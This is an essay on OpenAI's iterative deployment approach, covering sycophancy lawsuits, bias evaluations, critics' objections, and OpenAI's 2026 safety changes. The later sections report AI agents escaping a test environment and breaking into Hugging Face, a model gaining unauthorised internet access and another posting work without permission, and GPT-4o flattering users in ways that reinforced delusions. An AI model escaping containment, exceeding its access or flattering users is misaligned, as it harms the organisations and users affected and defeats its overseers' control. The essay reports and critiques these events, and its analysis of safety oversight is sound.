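Some former employees think OpenAI had years of warning. In 2020 the app Replika used the company's technology to offer AI companions. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that distraught users said they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. His former colleague Gretchen Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Others at OpenAI had argued at the time that adults should be free to do as they liked.

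In a December 2025 letter, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI and other AI companies to test for sycophantic and delusional answers and to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". OpenAI said it shared their concerns, according to The Epoch Times' *Tech companies should curb sycophantic and delusional AI outputs, attorneys general say*. Six months later the same coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports. A spokesperson said the company was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

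On 1 June 2026, Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI. Fischer (2026), in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*, reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature draws users "further and further into engagement" by simulating a personal connection, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

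PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes sycophancy as "a designed feature of GPT-4o" and reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI's own admission about the April update. OpenAI's reports describe the sycophancy as an accident. The evidence about HH does not fully support either description. None of the employees' accounts suggests that anyone intended the model to flatter users, but OpenAI chose HH partly because people liked it and came back to it, after its own specialists had objected to the way it talked.

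Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average could still include a small number of teenagers who use it for hours, and the heaviest users fared worst in OpenAI's own research with MIT.

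## The case for iterative deployment: policy documents, bias tests and the later record

Chen and Turley draw a more hopeful lesson from the failed GPT-4o update than the states suing OpenAI do. OpenAI released the update, users complained, and the company withdrew it, which is roughly how the two men think the process should work. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment. It releases systems early and often, watches how people use them, and corrects them based on what it learns.

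### The argument on the podcast

The guests never set out their reasoning in one place, but on OpenAI's podcast they rely on four premises:

- People who build a model are bad at judging how useful it will be.
- Nothing replaces feedback from real use.
- Frequent updates that the company can reverse lower the stakes of each one.
- Worst-case thinking belongs to catastrophic risks and shouldn't govern milder ones.

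Their best evidence that developers misjudge how useful their models are is ChatGPT itself, which satisfied Sutskever on perhaps half his questions and then became popular with the public. Turley also failed to predict that people would have fun with ChatGPT, which he expected to be strictly practical, or that they would plan home renovations with ImageGen, which he expected to be mainly good for memes. But if insiders are this bad at predicting what people will enjoy, they may be just as bad at predicting what will hurt them, which is a reason both to want feedback and to limit how many people a new model reaches at first.

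Turley says OpenAI used to release models as if they were hardware. A hardware company launches rarely, spends heavily on each launch and has to get it right, because it can't change the product afterwards. ChatGPT came to look more like software, with frequent updates, and if something doesn't work "you roll it back".

His example of a milder risk is faces in photographs. When OpenAI first let people upload images to ChatGPT, its staff debated whether to grey out every face. This would have avoided many problems, such as the model drawing conclusions about people from their faces or saying mean things about them. Mayne adds that an employer might use the model to judge job applicants. But greying out faces would also have stopped people from asking about their make-up, their haircut or a patch of eczema. Turley preferred to allow faces, study where that caused harm and adjust.

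In all of those harmless examples, people upload pictures of themselves. The harder cases involve pictures of somebody else. User feedback is a poor guide to harms that fall on other people, because they may never learn about the conversation and so can't complain about it.

For the most serious risks, such as an AI that might help someone make a biological weapon, Turley thinks OpenAI should instead plan for the worst case, and he says the company has its Preparedness Framework for this. OpenAI adopted the first version in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines harm as "severe" if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing a model that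 reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the "Critical" threshold.

This leaves a wide range of harms between a bad haircut and a biological weapon. The deaths and hospitalisations described in the last section were serious but fall far below the framework's bar. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover many smaller harms. Turley does say that different stakes call for different approaches, but his two examples are extremes, and OpenAI's most damaging failure with ChatGPT fell between them.

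### What the policy document adds

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published four months before the episode, gives the same argument a theoretical basis. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people at intellectual work in general), to arrive in a sudden leap, but now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. A sudden leap would justify exaggerated caution with weak models, because practising on them would teach little about AGI. If progress is continuous, working with each model helps OpenAI prepare for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

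Chen and Turley don't mention this assumption, and one of Turley's remarks is hard to reconcile with it. He attributes ImageGen's popularity to a "discontinuity where something suddenly works so well", and he expects similar moments with voice and video. The research may have progressed smoothly, but people's use of the product changed over a weekend. Such sudden changes are a problem for a company that relies on earlier use to anticipate later dangers.

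Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a similar objection in an interview for Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He said iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and small changes, but some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a lot from their predecessors. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the document was mostly very good but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

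OpenAI also defends early release on the grounds that gradual progress gives society time to adapt, a reason missing from the podcast's argument. Altman was later not fully satisfied with how his industry had used that time. In October 2026 he told John Collison, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), that the field hadn't done "a great job" of explaining why AI's potential downside is worth it.

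OpenAI is more cautious about the future in the document than on the podcast. If a model's risks ever outweigh its benefits, the company says it may test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

### Political neutrality as a test case

Political bias should suit iterative deployment, because it is seldom catastrophic and people complain about it loudly. Mayne recalls early accusations that ChatGPT was "woke". He blames the corporate, news and academic writing in the training text, and says that Musk, a prominent critic, got similar behaviour from the first version of his own chatbot, Grok. Chen thinks such complaints shouldn't be played down. He wants the default behaviour to be centred, with users able to steer it, within limits, towards conservative or liberal values. He calls finding that centre "a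 measurement problem".

Three months later, OpenAI published its attempt to measure political bias, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Researchers wrote roughly 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The immigration prompts include one about funding "racist border militarization" and another with the claim that "our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), based on five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a legitimate dispute, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

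GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. All the models stayed close to neutral when the question was calm, but less so when it was heated. Heated liberal prompts moved them further from neutral than heated conservative ones. The most common faults were voicing personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplifying the user's anger, which is closely related to sycophancy.

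OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, including recipes, homework and computer code. If 1% of responses touched on politics, up to one in a hundred of those could be biased. The prompts were in American English, and OpenAI left out answers that depend on web search, where the choice of sources can be biased.

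Another weakness is that OpenAI used one of its own models as the grader. Anthropic measures bias by giving a model paired requests from opposing political sides and comparing the answers. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. This shows that a bias score can depend on which model gives it, but not that OpenAI's scores are wrong, because OpenAI used different grading rules.

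People may also see bias where a grader doesn't. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Because Democrats saw the slant too, the finding is harder to dismiss as partisan. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted them when they did, which supports Chen's belief that models can be steered. However, the study came out before GPT-5, and it measured people's perceptions, while OpenAI measured how well answers followed its own rules.

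Chen's phrase therefore covers only half the difficulty, because somebody has to decide which disputes have more than one legitimate side before anyone can measure one-sided coverage. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica argued that OpenAI's talk of objectivity didn't match its aim, which his headline describes as stopping ChatGPT from validating users' political views (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*).

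This is mixed evidence for iterative deployment. Users told OpenAI about the problem very early, as Chen and Turley would predict, but the company took almost three years to publish this evaluation. It needed real conversations only for the 0.01% estimate, and could run the 500 prompts on any new model before customers used it.

Turley's other safeguard against bias is openness. He dislikes "secret system messages" that try to "hack the model into saying or not saying something", and offers the published Model Spec as the alternative. But when he said this, OpenAI didn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts, and outsiders mostly knew them from users who had got the model to repeat them. Anthropic had been posting the prompts for its Claude chatbot since August 2024. Turley may have meant only covert political instructions, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT had any, but users couldn't confirm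 this without the published prompts.

### Objections from former staff and outside critics

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accepts iterative deployment but thinks OpenAI has misdescribed its best example, the release of GPT-2. OpenAI announced this early language model, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Critics said the fear was overblown or the decision was a publicity stunt. OpenAI gave some news outlets access to a demo, then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model.

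In its March 2025 document, OpenAI presents this as the "outsized caution" of people who expected AI to advance in leaps. Brundage, who took part in the release discussions, disputed this on X, in remarks quoted by Nolan. He said that "none of it" rested on such an expectation, that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared lessons along the way, and that many security experts had thanked it. He worried that under the new account, people with concerns would have to produce "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", or OpenAI would "just keep shipping".

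Brundage was there, and the order of events supports him. A partial release followed by a full one is iterative deployment by any ordinary definition. His account also shows that iterative deployment doesn't require a quick release to everyone. Nolan reports that the document doesn't mention "staged deployment", which usually means trying a model on small groups first. This criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI does mention trusted users and constrained environments, though only as possibilities for riskier future models.

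Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI's pre-release testing answers this criticism only if the company follows its own procedures, as Rosie Campbell's testimony shows. Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until it disbanded in 2024, and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026, Piedmont Exedra reports. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

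Campbell didn't claim that the model was very dangerous, but she said that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Under cross-examination she agreed that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Her evidence is a bigger problem for Turley's argument than the low risk suggests, because he wants OpenAI to reserve its strictest treatment for the most dangerous models, and it can't know whether a model is one of them if the release skips the review.

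Competition gives companies a reason to skip or shorten such reviews. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. According to AiNews, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce any adjustment publicly. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards would have to stay stronger than the industry norm. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but it would judge for itself whether it had met them, and the last one would weaken if the industry norm fell.

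The hardest objection to answer concerns damage that a rollback can't repair. The harm from a bad release has two parts:

total harm = (harm per day × days until withdrawal) + lasting harm

Turley's software model reduces the number of days a problem lasts, depending on how quickly somebody notices it, but does nothing about lasting harm. A rollback can restore an earlier version of the chatbot, but it can't reverse a suicide or recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them. In a harmless example from 2026, one of OpenAI's models publicly posted some work without permission. The company quickly withdrew the post, but others had already used the idea in their own work, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

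Turley could answer that this is why he makes an exception for catastrophes, and that most features do almost no lasting harm. That argument works for haircuts, but less well for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people confide in.

### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called it OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Ben Thompson and Brockman debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the attack. California sued on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Anthropic and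 Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under evaluation got into real organisations' systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to SmarterX. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, and it expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments.

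Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who helped fire Altman, welcomed the pause. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) expressed less confidence that they would, given market pressure. It also reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems and its head of ethics had recently left. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September.

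A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's precautions into three stages: research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff may use it and another before its public release.

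Some of this applies Turley's exception. He said worst-case thinking suits catastrophic risks, and OpenAI slowed down when a model seemed to be approaching the company's threshold for one. But his argument also assumes that OpenAI chooses when a model makes contact with the world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made contact through a test, so caution at release would have come too late. As recently as May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied mainly to models it had released externally, and to internal ones only in some cases. By the end of September, OpenAI wanted to require structured safety documentation before "continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

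For the most powerful models, the burden of proof has also moved. With faces, Turley wanted to allow the feature and then look for harm. Altman has since told Fortune that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible case that people can control and monitor it.

OpenAI sees more continuity. On 20 July it described how a model built for long tasks had failed in unexpected ways during limited use by staff. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do (OpenAI). This is a reasonable defence of iterative deployment, but the method has changed, since a small group used this model under close watch. That is closer to what Brundage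 says OpenAI did with GPT-2 than to ChatGPT's launch.

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of that launch. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. Altman added that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures grows. The plan keeps the step-by-step progress of iterative deployment, but developers would have to meet safety conditions before each step.

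Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd that one of the people best placed to slow AI down was asking for limits on it. The case for shared limits is stronger than he allows, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the same day that his company was delaying the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

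Shared limits require a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing one partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well, on average, a model predicts each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and lower is better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity look lower.

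Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 1,050 units. If one splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their averages per token are 0.70 and about 0.53. Only the second model would be below a limit of 0.6. Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would still have to agree on what a developer must prove before crossing the limit and who checks the proof.
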